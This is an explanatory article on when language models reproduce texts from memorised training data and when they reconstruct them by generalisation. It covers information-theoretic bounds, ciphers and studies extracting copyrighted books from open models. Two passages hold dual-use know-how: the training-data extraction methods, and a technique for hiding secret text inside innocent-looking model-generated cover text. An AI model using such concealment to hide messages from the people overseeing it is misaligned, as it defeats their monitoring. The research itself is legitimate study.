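# Memorisation and generalisation in language models: when a model can decode a text it never saw, and when it needs the original in its training data

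## What it means for a language model to reconstruct a text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by training a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, on an enormous collection of writing. The trained model can sometimes reconstruct a text, which means producing a specific original from a part of it, a damaged version of it or a code for it. For example, a capable model given the start of a famous novel's first line will usually supply the rest. Often this is because the novel was in the collection and training left some record of it in the weights. But models also reconstruct texts that were never in the collection, sometimes in surprising detail, and the output alone may not show whether the model was trained on the original.

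### Tokens, probabilities and pretraining

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones. For example, "This is preposterous!" might become six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of over 250 studies). Each model has a fixed vocabulary, generally of 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Given any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

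Pretraining makes those probabilities useful. The developer feeds in text from the collection, the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability. This is repeated across billions or trillions of tokens. The finished network has no file of documents to consult, so it has to build any text it reproduces token by token from its weights and the prompt, which is the text the user supplies.

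The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. For three tokens,

P(t₁, t₂, t₃) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂),

where the upright bar means "given". Take "Call me Ishmael", the opening of *Moby-Dick*, and count each word as one token. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model gives "Call" a probability of 0.001 as the first word of a text, "me" 0.05 after "Call", and "Ishmael" 0.4 after "Call me". The product is 0.00002, or one in 50,000. Now suppose a second model, trained on the same collection minus the novel and every quotation from it. It might rate the first two words just as highly, since plenty of other sentences begin "Call me", but give "Ishmael" only 0.0001. Its product is one in 200 million. The whole difference comes from the last token, the one place where a record of this particular book matters.

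A model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Researchers who test for memorisation usually have it pick the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Given "Call me", the first model would then write "Ishmael" as long as no other token had a probability above 0.4.

A base model has had only pretraining. It continues text and has not been specifically trained to do what a user asks. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of instructions carried out well, often followed by training that rewards the answers people prefer. A reasoning model has also been trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. The distinction matters for reconstruction. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) gave models passages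 whose content words they had replaced with nonsense, and only the reasoning models restored them well.

### Continuing, filling in and restoring

Most research on memorisation uses continuation, in which the tester supplies the opening of a text and checks whether the model writes the rest. According to the Stanford AI Lab, most models with around seven billion weights can do this with the first sentence of the first Harry Potter book. Given the words from "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley" to "perfectly normal", they add "thank you very much".

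In a gap-filling task, the model gets the text before and after a gap. Lupyan and Yang discuss the phrase "my BLANK and I", where the original had "wife". In one context, models consistently offered "partner" or "spouse", and never "husband" or "friend". In a passage about training a dog, they offered "dog". The surrounding text can evidently narrow down the meaning of a missing word closely without determining which synonym the original used.

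Restoration starts from a complete but altered text. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give an example in which "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" became "He dragged a spare chair". The nonsense sentence alone gives no reason to choose "chair" over "table". Unless it guesses correctly by luck, a model must use the surrounding passage or a stored record of the original.

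In all these tasks the model predicts tokens from whatever the prompt contains, but the standard of success varies. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) counts a completion as exact only if greedy decoding yields the expected ending token for token. It also defines a looser standard that allows a small share of edits. Lupyan and Yang scored restored passages by embedding similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts to measure how close they are in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. Writing "spouse" for "wife" fails the exact test but lowers the similarity score very little.

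### Where a right answer comes from

Recall, or memorisation, is reconstruction that works because the training data left a record of that particular text in the weights. Generalisation is reconstruction that works from patterns and facts learned from other texts. "Record" is meant loosely here. Liu and colleagues point out that calling a text memorised means only that the right prompt can induce a near-copy of it. This does not mean that anyone could extract an arbitrary document from the model on request.

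A language model that successfully reconstructs a text can draw on three sources: the stored wording of the text, stored facts about its subject, and general patterns of language. Generalisation covers the last two, but they are worth keeping apart. Suppose a student writes an essay on *Casablanca* and never puts it online. One sentence reads, "Rick puts Ilsa on the plane to Lisbon and walks off into the fog with Captain Renault, an ending I only believed the second time." Someone blanks out the content words (the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and most adverbs) throughout the essay and asks a model to restore them.

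The essay is an excluded text, meaning one that was not in the model's pretraining data, so the model has no stored wording for it. An included text is one that was in that data. The film is famous, though, and the training data will have held plot summaries, reviews and very likely the script. If other parts of the essay identify the film, the model can get Rick, Ilsa, Lisbon and the fog from stored facts. Patterns of English also help, because people get put *on* planes and walk *off into* things. The student's own remark is harder to reconstruct. A model might well work out that the student had doubts about the ending, but it would need luck to produce the words "only believed the second time". Testing a model on excluded texts therefore rules out stored wording as a source of success but leaves stored facts and patterns of English, and how much these can supply depends heavily on how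 well known the subject is.

Lupyan and Yang report a real case of this kind. An unpublished student essay introduces a film character, Chow Mo-wan, who moves into an apartment with his spouse. Given the nonsense-word version, a model wrote of "a man, Chow", who moves into an apartment building with his wife. The surname could have come from knowledge of the film, but not from English grammar.

General patterns are sometimes enough for a model to match a text exactly. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the training sequences that a family of open models reproduced exactly. They use "recitation" for sequences with at least six copies in the training data, "reconstruction" for sequences that follow a template, such as a repeated phrase or a rising count, and "recollection" for everything else. Their sense of "reconstruction" is much narrower than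 the one used above. They note that a model that has learned a template can produce a sequence built on it without error, even if that sequence never appeared in training.

A model can also reproduce a text it never saw by using facts it learned from other texts. The Stanford AI Lab gave Pythia 6.9B, an open model, part of a list of medical abbreviations, ending at "SGOT:". The model wrote "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and continued with the next entries, matching a sequence that occurs exactly once in its training data. An earlier saved version of the model, from before training had reached that sequence, produced the same words, so the match is not evidence of memorisation after a single exposure. The earlier version could probably do this because the expansions are standard and appear in many other medical texts.

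A model can draw on both memorised text and general knowledge of the language within one sentence. The same researchers traced which parts of the Harry Potter prompt influenced which words of the continuation. "Thank" depended on the name Dursley, while "much" depended only on the "thank" and "very" just before it, as it would in almost any English sentence. A prompt changed to "Mr and Mrs Slytherin", living at number twenty-one, produced the same ending. The researchers suggest that models may store information about only some of the tokens in a memorised passage and fill the gaps with general knowledge of the language. If so, even word-for-word reproduction depends partly on generalisation.

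### Why "was it in the training data?" is hard to answer

Separating recall from generalisation requires knowing whether a text was in the training data, and outsiders cannot find this out for most commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

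Courts can also lack evidence of what a model was trained on. *Like Company v Google* is a Hungarian case about a chatbot's reuse of news articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles. The opinion does presume that the chatbot used the articles when it answered. A chatbot connected to the web can fetch a page and repeat it without reconstructing the text from its weights, so a test of recall or generalisation has to rule this out.

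Some models, such as OLMo-2, have open training data that researchers can search and alter. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) sampled documents, found many that OLMo-2 continued word for word, especially software licences, and removed every exact occurrence of 1,000 such sequences from the data for a new training run.

Even with access to the training data, someone has to decide what counts as inclusion. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines a writer who sues a developer and receives ten trillion tokens of training data. Searching for the exact words of the writer's article would miss a paraphrase, a copy with different capitalisation or a Chinese translation. Comparing everything by meaning would take too much computation at that size. In practice, developers look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens, so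 the answer depends on the *n* they choose.

The problem is worse for texts that are widely copied. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) gives Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech as an example of a text whose words appear in training data far more often than most. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reports a 61-word sentence that occurs more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used training dataset. Deleting a famous book from the data would leave its best-known lines in reviews, school essays and lists of quotations.

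Developers filter out repeated texts, a step known as deduplication, but near-duplicates, which differ only slightly from one another, get through. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication reduced memorisation of sequences repeated up to about 100 times but did not help with those repeated more often. The paper suggests this is because any method fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies.

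In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much altered copies of a text contribute to its memorisation. They further trained four small models on data containing artificial 100-token sequences and altered copies of them, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A copy with ten tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 exact copies, and one with half its tokens replaced to 0.13 to 0.19. Altered copies are also common. In SlimPajama, a collection already deduplicated by document, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 with about a tenth of the tokens edited, and over 20,000 under a looser standard of similarity.

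The most direct evidence comes from retraining. Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half a model completed exactly when given the first. A model with 1.6 billion weights did this for about 150,000 sequences. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences and trained a new model on the remaining data, which still completed up to 40% of them. When they instead deleted any passage sharing as few as five consecutive tokens with a target, the figure dropped to about 1%, and more of the remaining completions were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers also searched the original data for a random handful of the sequences that models still completed, and found near-duplicates every time. The 40% is therefore weak evidence that models can produce unseen texts, since much of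 it probably reflects texts whose near-duplicates stayed in the training data. However, the largest of these models had only 2.8 billion weights, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what larger ones can infer.

Researchers who need a properly excluded text therefore tend to pick one written after the developer gathered the training data, as Liu and colleagues did with a recent news article in a further experiment, or one that never went online, like the student essays that Lupyan and Yang used. The model can still be familiar with the subject, but it has no stored wording of the text. Researchers can then ask how much of a text a model can restore from facts and general patterns alone, and which parts it gets right only when the original was in its training data.

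## How much of a missing text can be inferred, and how much must be stored

Information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information, lets us quantify how much of a missing text can be inferred and how much must be stored. Its unit is the bit, the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among four takes two bits, and choosing among eight takes three. In general, specifying an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so less probable outcomes take more bits.

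### Counting the missing bits

Suppose a tester gives a model a clue, such as a damaged copy of a text, and the model assigns the original a probability of p(text | clue). The information still missing is

−log₂ p(text | clue).

If no bits are missing, the clue and what the model has learned together determine every word. If 10 bits are missing, the model has about a one in a thousand chance of producing the original, and each further missing bit halves that chance.

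The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so the bits needed to encode them add up. In the invented example of "Call me Ishmael", the phrase takes 15.6 bits with the model trained on *Moby-Dick* and 27.6 with the one trained without it. The whole gap comes from "Ishmael", which takes 1.3 bits with the first model and 13.3 with the second. If a tester supplies "Call me" as a clue, neither model needs bits for those two words, and the gap remains 12 bits.

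The bits that specify a text exactly must therefore come from the clue, from what the model learned in training, or from lucky guesses. A program with no knowledge of language would need roughly 17 bits to specify each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, the upper limit used in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026). *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) found that the open model Llama-3.3-70B needed only about 3.7 bits a token for 925 stories from the online forum Reddit, so the model's own knowledge supplied around 13 of the 17 bits. Some of that knowledge may have been memory of the stories themselves, since stories posted online can end up in training data.

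Greedy decoding can fail to reproduce a text exactly even when the total number of missing bits is small. If the right word has a probability of 0.45 and a synonym has 0.5, only 1.2 bits are missing, but the model writes the synonym every time.

### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon measured how much of a text a person can predict. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting spaces as letters. After a wrong guess, Shannon revealed the right letter before the subject moved on to the next. The subject guessed 89 of the 129 letters correctly. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

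Shannon then wrote the passage out again with a dash for every correct guess, so that "THE ROOM WAS NOT" became `----ROO------NOT`. In principle, this reduced text keeps all the information in the original. An identical twin of the subject, who always made the same guesses, could restore the whole passage without ever having seen it, because the twin would guess correctly wherever there is a dash and could read the letter everywhere else. The reduced text only has to store what the subject could not guess, since the twin can infer the rest from knowledge of English.

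In a second version, the subject kept guessing each letter until it was right. Out of 102 letters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five. From results like these, Shannon calculated that a letter of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a reader who knows the 100 letters before it, compared with about 4.8 bits for a random choice among 27 symbols. Shannon also had the subject work backwards, guessing each letter from the ones that followed. The subject found this much harder but scored only slightly lower, which suggests that the text after a gap is nearly as useful as the text before it.

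Language models can now do the same prediction task with much more context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four open models with between one and eight billion weights on web text. With 100 characters of context, the number of bits needed per character was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context they tried. As the context grew, the models could predict a larger share of tokens with near certainty. A damaged passage is therefore easier to restore inside a long document than on its own.

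The amount of information that must be stored also depends on the type of text. Zhong and colleagues found that children's stories needed less per token than adult fiction, and poetry needed more. Scheibner and colleagues also found that poetry needed more than web text or Wikipedia, but they could not tell whether the poems themselves or the models' training data caused the difference. A low figure alone also does not show whether the model relied on recall or generalisation.

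### Turning predictions into exact compression

Arithmetic coding compresses text using a computer program in place of the twin. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The encoder then divides that interval among the possible second letters in the same way. I has a probability of 0.6 after A, and its share runs from 0.09 to 0.36. Two more divisions, for X and the final I, leave a narrow interval whose width equals the probability of the whole string. The encoder picks a binary fraction inside it, 0.0101010, and the seven digits after the point are the compressed text.

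To decode the bits, a program with the same model makes the same divisions. The number lies between 0 and 0.45, so the first letter is A. It also lies between 0.09 and 0.36, so the second is I, and so on to the end. The code is never more than two bits longer than −log₂ of the text's probability. The number of missing bits is therefore almost exactly the size of the file this model would need to restore the text without error. Pretraining reduces this number by raising the probability of the actual next token, which shortens the token's code.

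Delétang and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. The model compressed the text to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the compression program gzip. The 8.3% excludes the model itself, which the decoder also needs. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the original text.

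Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so part of the 8.3% may reflect recall. The results for pictures are better evidence of generalisation. The model, trained mainly on text, reduced small fragments of photographs to less than half their size and did better than PNG, a format designed for images. It probably had no stored copies of the photographs, so it must have picked up regularities from the earlier part of each fragment. Random data, which has no regularities, did not shrink at all.

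Exact reconstruction requires enough bits, but having them may not be sufficient. In arithmetic coding, a separate program tracks the intervals, and a language model that receives only the compressed digits can struggle to learn from them. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) suggests two possible reasons. The model may be unable to simulate the probabilities that the compressor used, or it may lose track of the coder's running state. The paper reports an attempt to make the task easier by restarting the coder after every 16 bits.

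### Composing a new passage or finding an old one

In a hypothetical passage with all 100 content words removed, the surrounding text narrows each missing word to 64 equally likely candidates, leaving 6 bits of uncertainty per word. If knowing one word doesn't help predict the others, a model that writes the passage without having stored it lacks 600 bits of the information needed to reproduce it. Its chance of producing the exact original is one in 2⁶⁰⁰, or about one in 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

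Suppose that training left a complete record of ten billion passages in the weights, including this one. Picking one passage out of ten billion takes log₂ 10,000,000,000, or about 33 bits, and identifying the passage gives all 100 of its words. A clue can therefore identify a stored passage even if it is far too weak to determine a text the model never saw. Twenty Questions works the same way. Rinberg and colleagues point out that roughly 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one object among millions. This works only if the player asking the questions already knows of the object.

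The remaining text of the damaged passage could easily supply 33 bits. If its function words, punctuation and word order form a pattern that an unrelated passage would share with a probability of one in 2⁵⁰, the chance of even one accidental match among ten billion stored passages is about one in 110,000.

The passage might also be new, which raises the requirement a little. If only one in a hundred passages the model receives comes from the stored collection, each stored passage starts with a probability of one in a trillion, or about 40 bits. A 50-bit pattern is still enough, because it makes the odds about 1,100 to 1 that the passage is the stored one and not a new text that has the same pattern by chance.

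The 600 bits are still needed in the second case, but training stored them in the weights in advance, and each weight can hold only a limited number of bits. A real model also has no list of complete passages to search, and its record of a text may be partial. If the record reduces the uncertainty about each word from 6 bits to 1, the model would get about half the words right but would still need another 100 bits to reproduce the exact passage.

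How much is missing also depends on whether the exact wording must be recovered or only the meaning. If 4 of the 6 bits only distinguish between synonyms, recovering the meaning takes 200 bits instead of 600. Rinberg and colleagues measured a comparable reduction in chatbot answers. When they had a model restate an answer succinctly, the compressed restatement took about half as many bits as the original answer.

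### Why more text solves a letter cipher but not a word code

A codebreaker can often restore an enciphered text exactly without having seen the original. In a letter-substitution cipher, each letter has one fixed substitute, so every E might become Q. There are 26 × 25 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, and specifying one takes 88 bits. Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) works out the unicity distance, which is the length of enciphered text a codebreaker needs before only one solution is left.

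Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, gives a short derivation. Trying every key on a message of r letters produces about 2⁸⁸ candidate texts, nearly all of them gibberish. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but in English it carries only about 1.5. The other 3.2 bits are redundancy, the constraints that make some letters predictable from others, such as the U that follows Q. Only one in 2^(3.2r) strings of r letters is meaningful English, so the expected number of meaningful candidates is

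2^(88.4 − 3.2r).

This reaches one when r = 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. At 15 letters, the formula gives more than a trillion meaningful candidates. At 40 letters, the chance that any wrong candidate makes sense is around one in 800 billion.

Shannon's estimate was about 30 letters. The true figure may be lower, because a short message does not use the whole alphabet. *Information Theory* (2005), a set of course notes, estimates that a 30-letter message contains about 14 different letters. Only about 60 bits of the key then matter, and with a slightly lower figure for redundancy, the notes give 22 letters.

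The argument depends on the key having a fixed size. Each additional letter of the message then adds 3.2 bits of redundancy without adding uncertainty about the key. If every distinct content word instead has its own random nonsense substitute, and most of these words occur only once, the key becomes a list with an entry for each word, so it grows with the text.

In the earlier illustration, identifying one of 20,000 possible content words takes 14.3 bits, of which context supplies 8.3 and leaves 6. A passage with 100 such words therefore leaves 600 bits of uncertainty, and one with 200 leaves 1,200. A longer passage may make the subject clearer and so reduce the uncertainty about each word, but that uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero before the exact text could be recovered.

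Shannon noted that a simple substitution preserves only the pattern of repetitions. Letters give a rich pattern because most of them recur constantly. A nonsense word that occurs once has no such pattern, and if its form is random, it carries no information about the word it replaced. A word that occurs five times is easier to work out because the same candidate has to fit in all five places. Shannon therefore limited the formula to "the usual types of ciphers (not codes)", where a code is a system that replaces whole words or phrases.

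The extreme case is the one-time pad, which uses a fresh random key for every letter. As Pommerening notes, its unicity distance is infinite, so no amount of encrypted text is enough to recover the original. A nonsense-word text is easier to decode because its function words, endings and word order still limit what each missing word could be, though often not to a single synonym.

### Exact recovery of texts that the model never saw

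If the clue carries enough information, a model can reproduce an unseen text word for word. Subramani, Bowman and Cho showed this in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* (2019) with LSTMs, an older type of neural network. They trained the models on up to 50 million news sentences published before November 2010, then froze the weights so nothing more could be stored in them. For each of 100 sentences from that November, an optimisation procedure searched for a vector (a list of numbers) that made the sentence as probable as possible when added to the network's internal state at every step. The model then had to write the sentence from the vector alone.

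With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the largest model scored 99% on exact match. With 128 numbers it scored only 12.5%, and the smallest model never scored above 73% at any vector size. Longer sentences were harder, and after one wrong word the models rarely got another right.

Subramani and colleagues also tried strings of random tokens. The model often reproduced short strings correctly, but recovery fell quickly beyond about 25 tokens. It reproduced sentences from talks almost perfectly, although their style is very different from that of news. The vector therefore held only part of the sentence, and the model supplied the rest from the general patterns of English it had learned.

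In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) got the same effect with newer models and longer texts. They added one new token to the vocabulary and adjusted only the vector that represents it. To avoid text from the training data, they used a recent blog post, cut into 20 pieces of 100 characters and 20 of 1,000. They also used 20 Spanish passages, averaging 237 tokens, from a university website.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | 100-character pieces recovered | 1,000-character pieces recovered |
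|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 17 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Llama 3.1 8B also recovered all the Spanish passages. This is less surprising given the size of its vector, which can hold about 65,000 bits at 16 bits a number, while 1,000 characters of plain text take up 8,000 even without compression. But GPT-2 recovered none of the longer pieces, even though its vector can hold about 12,000 bits, which should also be enough. This suggests that the vector's capacity is only useful if the model can turn its contents into the right predictions.

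The researchers needed the original text to make these vectors, so they are not clues in the ordinary sense. Making them for a 1,000-character piece with Llama 3.1 8B took about 700 rounds of optimisation, or roughly two minutes on a powerful graphics chip. Sastre and Rosá could not get the model to do anything with the vectors except reproduce the text. The experiments are evidence that a model can write a passage exactly without a record of it in the weights, but not that it could have inferred the passage from a damaged copy.

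The code can even be another readable text. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes a method close to Shannon's second guessing game. A language model ranks all the possible tokens at each position in the secret text, and the program records the rank of the actual token. For "The current government has repeatedly failed", the ranks are 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. The model then starts from a secret prompt about roast boar and, at each step, writes the token at the next recorded rank. The result begins "How lovely served with sweet roasted". Anyone with the same model and the secret prompt can recover the ranks from this new text and use them to regenerate the secret text.

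The ranks identify every token, so the model doesn't need to have seen the secret text. Norelli and Bronstein tested the method with Llama 3 8B on Reddit posts newer than the model, cut to 85 tokens. They hid each of three posts in 100 cover texts. The model gave the cover texts about the same probability as real posts, but usually a lower probability than the post they concealed.

A secret's predictability affects how convincing the cover text is more than whether the secret can be recovered. When the secret was a string of 32 random-looking letters and digits, the ranks were high and the cover text was gibberish. Recovery depends on the sender and receiver computing exactly the same ranks. A slightly different version of the model would change the ranks, and running the same model on a different type of graphics chip might too.

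## How a model recalls a text word for word

When Sastre and Rosá got models to write out text that was not in their training data, the information came from a vector the researchers had built from that text. A model that recalls a text already has most of the information in its weights, and a few opening words may be enough to prompt the recall. Researchers study recall mainly through extraction, which means getting a model to output a training text word for word or nearly so. The results vary enormously between books. One open model can write out almost all of the first Harry Potter novel but very little of most other books tested.

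### The standard test

The tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training data and splits them in half. The first 50 tokens become the prompt, the model continues by greedy decoding, and the tester compares the output with the other 50. The passage counts as extracted only if every token matches.

A test of recall needs a fairly long continuation because short ones are often easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (*Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles. The model completed 10-token endings from articles newer than its training data about a quarter as often as those from articles it had trained on. It almost never completed 50-token endings from the newer articles.

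The test can also miss text that the model has clearly stored. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 1 13B with the passage from *The Great Gatsby* about Tom and Daisy being careless people. The model's continuation matched the book except that it ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so it failed the standard test.

### Calculating the chance of an exact match

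A more sensitive version of the test measures the probability, p, that the model will produce the exact continuation. The tester feeds in all 100 tokens at once, reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the last 50, and multiplies these together. The calculation assumes a common way of generating text, in which the model picks each token at random from the 40 most probable, with more probable tokens picked more often. For the *Gatsby* passage, p is 14.3%, so the model would write the exact ending about once in seven attempts. Greedy decoding never produces it, because the version with the ellipsis is slightly more probable, at 14.8%.

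Researchers who use this method usually count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%. Over 50 tokens, that requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which is equivalent to about 10 missing bits for the whole continuation. By comparison, Llama-3.3-70B was missing about 3.7 bits per token on stories from Reddit. At that rate, it would be missing 185 bits over 50 tokens and would have a one in 5 × 10⁵⁵ chance of writing them exactly.

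### Counting near matches

The probability calculation covers only the exact ending, so it still leaves out the version with the ellipsis. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of endings within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

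There are too many such endings to check them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing two of the 50 gives more than a trillion possibilities. Repeatedly sampling from the model is also slow, because a reliable estimate for a passage near the 0.1% threshold takes around 100,000 outputs. The researchers instead used beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step, in this case 20. They collected up to 800 finished endings and added up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. The search can miss some endings, so the total is a minimum. For the *Gatsby* passage it was 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact ending.

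They then compared the four ways of counting on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in OLMo 2 32B's training data:

| | Greedy decoding | Probability of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Within five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

Each change alone more than doubles the count, and together they quadruple it. Articles published after training ended stayed close to zero on every measure, so the extra cases are not just good guesses allowed by a looser standard.

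Sometimes the exact test fails only because of formatting. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages reached the threshold only when near matches counted. For 1,289 of these, the exact ending had zero probability. In one case, the model's version differed by a single space after a dash and had a probability of 77.7%. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included several editions of the novel. If so, the model may have accurately memorised a different edition from the one used in the test.

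### Stored but out of reach

Training can leave a record of a passage in the weights even if the model's probability of producing it is far below the 0.1% threshold. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, with a book by the same author that came out after training ended. Apart from quotations of older works, no 50-token ending in the later book had a probability above 10⁻²¹, or about 70 missing bits. Endings covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had higher probabilities than that, which is good evidence that training left some record of them.

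Most of this text would be practically impossible to extract from the model. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, the model would reproduce only 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. The researchers therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if there is evidence of a record and the model can reproduce the text within a realistic number of attempts.

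### Two hundred books and fourteen models

An average over random passages can hide a book that a model has stored from beginning to end. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore tested books one at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 that spread through file-sharing and that several developers used for training. They picked half at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, which makes the Llama models.

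For each book, the researchers moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that the model would complete the window's first 50 tokens with its exact 50-token ending. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 overlapping passages. The researchers defined a book's coverage as the share of its text that falls inside at least one extracted ending.

Most of the 14 models reproduced almost nothing from most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the most, but its coverage was below 2% for most books, and only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from it. But it had stored effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%.

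Including a book in the training data is not enough to make a model recall it, and models trained on the same book differed widely in how much they recalled. Three models had trained on Books3, and with the threshold raised to 1%, coverage of the Harry Potter novel was 90.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, 25.5% for the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for Pythia 12B. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, no model reached 0.4%.

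Recall also depends on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A longer prompt seems to help the model recall text it has memorised, but it cannot make the model recall text it has not memorised. For a novel published in 2025, after the model's training, coverage was zero at every prompt length, except for the copyright notice.

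Nearly every large model reproduced a few of the same passages. The seven largest all reproduced the same two passages from *Beloved* that contain lines people often quote online. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced no text unique to Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but it did reproduce passages from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech that appear in the book. Extracting a famous passage from a model is therefore weak evidence that the book containing it was in the model's training data.

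### A whole novel from six tokens

High coverage does not guarantee that a model can write a book from start to finish, because the model is given 50 tokens of the real text at the start of every window. Cooper and colleagues tried this harder task with Llama 3.1 70B and the Harry Potter novel. Their prompt was "Mr. and Mrs. D", six tokens from the first line. The model then generated the book 50 tokens at a time by beam search. At each step, its prompt was the most recent text, up to 3,000 tokens, so it soon had only its own output to work from. The researchers' program also added the heading of each new chapter, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter.

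The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 out of 1 on a measure based on long runs of matching words. Most differences were in spacing, capitals and the marking of italics, although the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Six tokens can carry only about 100 bits, so nearly all the information in the copy must have come from the weights.

In the LSTM experiments by Subramani and colleagues, one wrong word usually ruined the rest of the sentence. Llama recovered from small errors, probably because thousands of tokens of nearly correct text still identified the right place in the book. With longer prompts, the probability of the exact continuation came close to 100% throughout the novel. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

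### Why popular books come out more easily

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and had it continue from its own output, 30 tokens at a time. The model produced a close copy of the whole book.

They also tested whether a model recalls popular books better. For 32 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, they gave the model 500 tokens of the text at a time and compared its next 30 tokens with the original. They scored each match by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Each book's median score had a correlation of 0.5 with its number of ratings on the review site Goodreads. *The Communist Manifesto* scored 0.95, *Alice* 0.91 and *Romeo and Juliet* 0.76.

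This is probably because popular books have more copies and quotations online, so they occur more often in training data. The number of Goodreads ratings is only a rough guide to how often a book occurs there. In an earlier test on nine books with the Llama 3.1 70B base model, *The First Book of Adam and Eve* was among the five with high scores despite having only 344 ratings. Two older books with two ratings or fewer scored low, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had trained on them.

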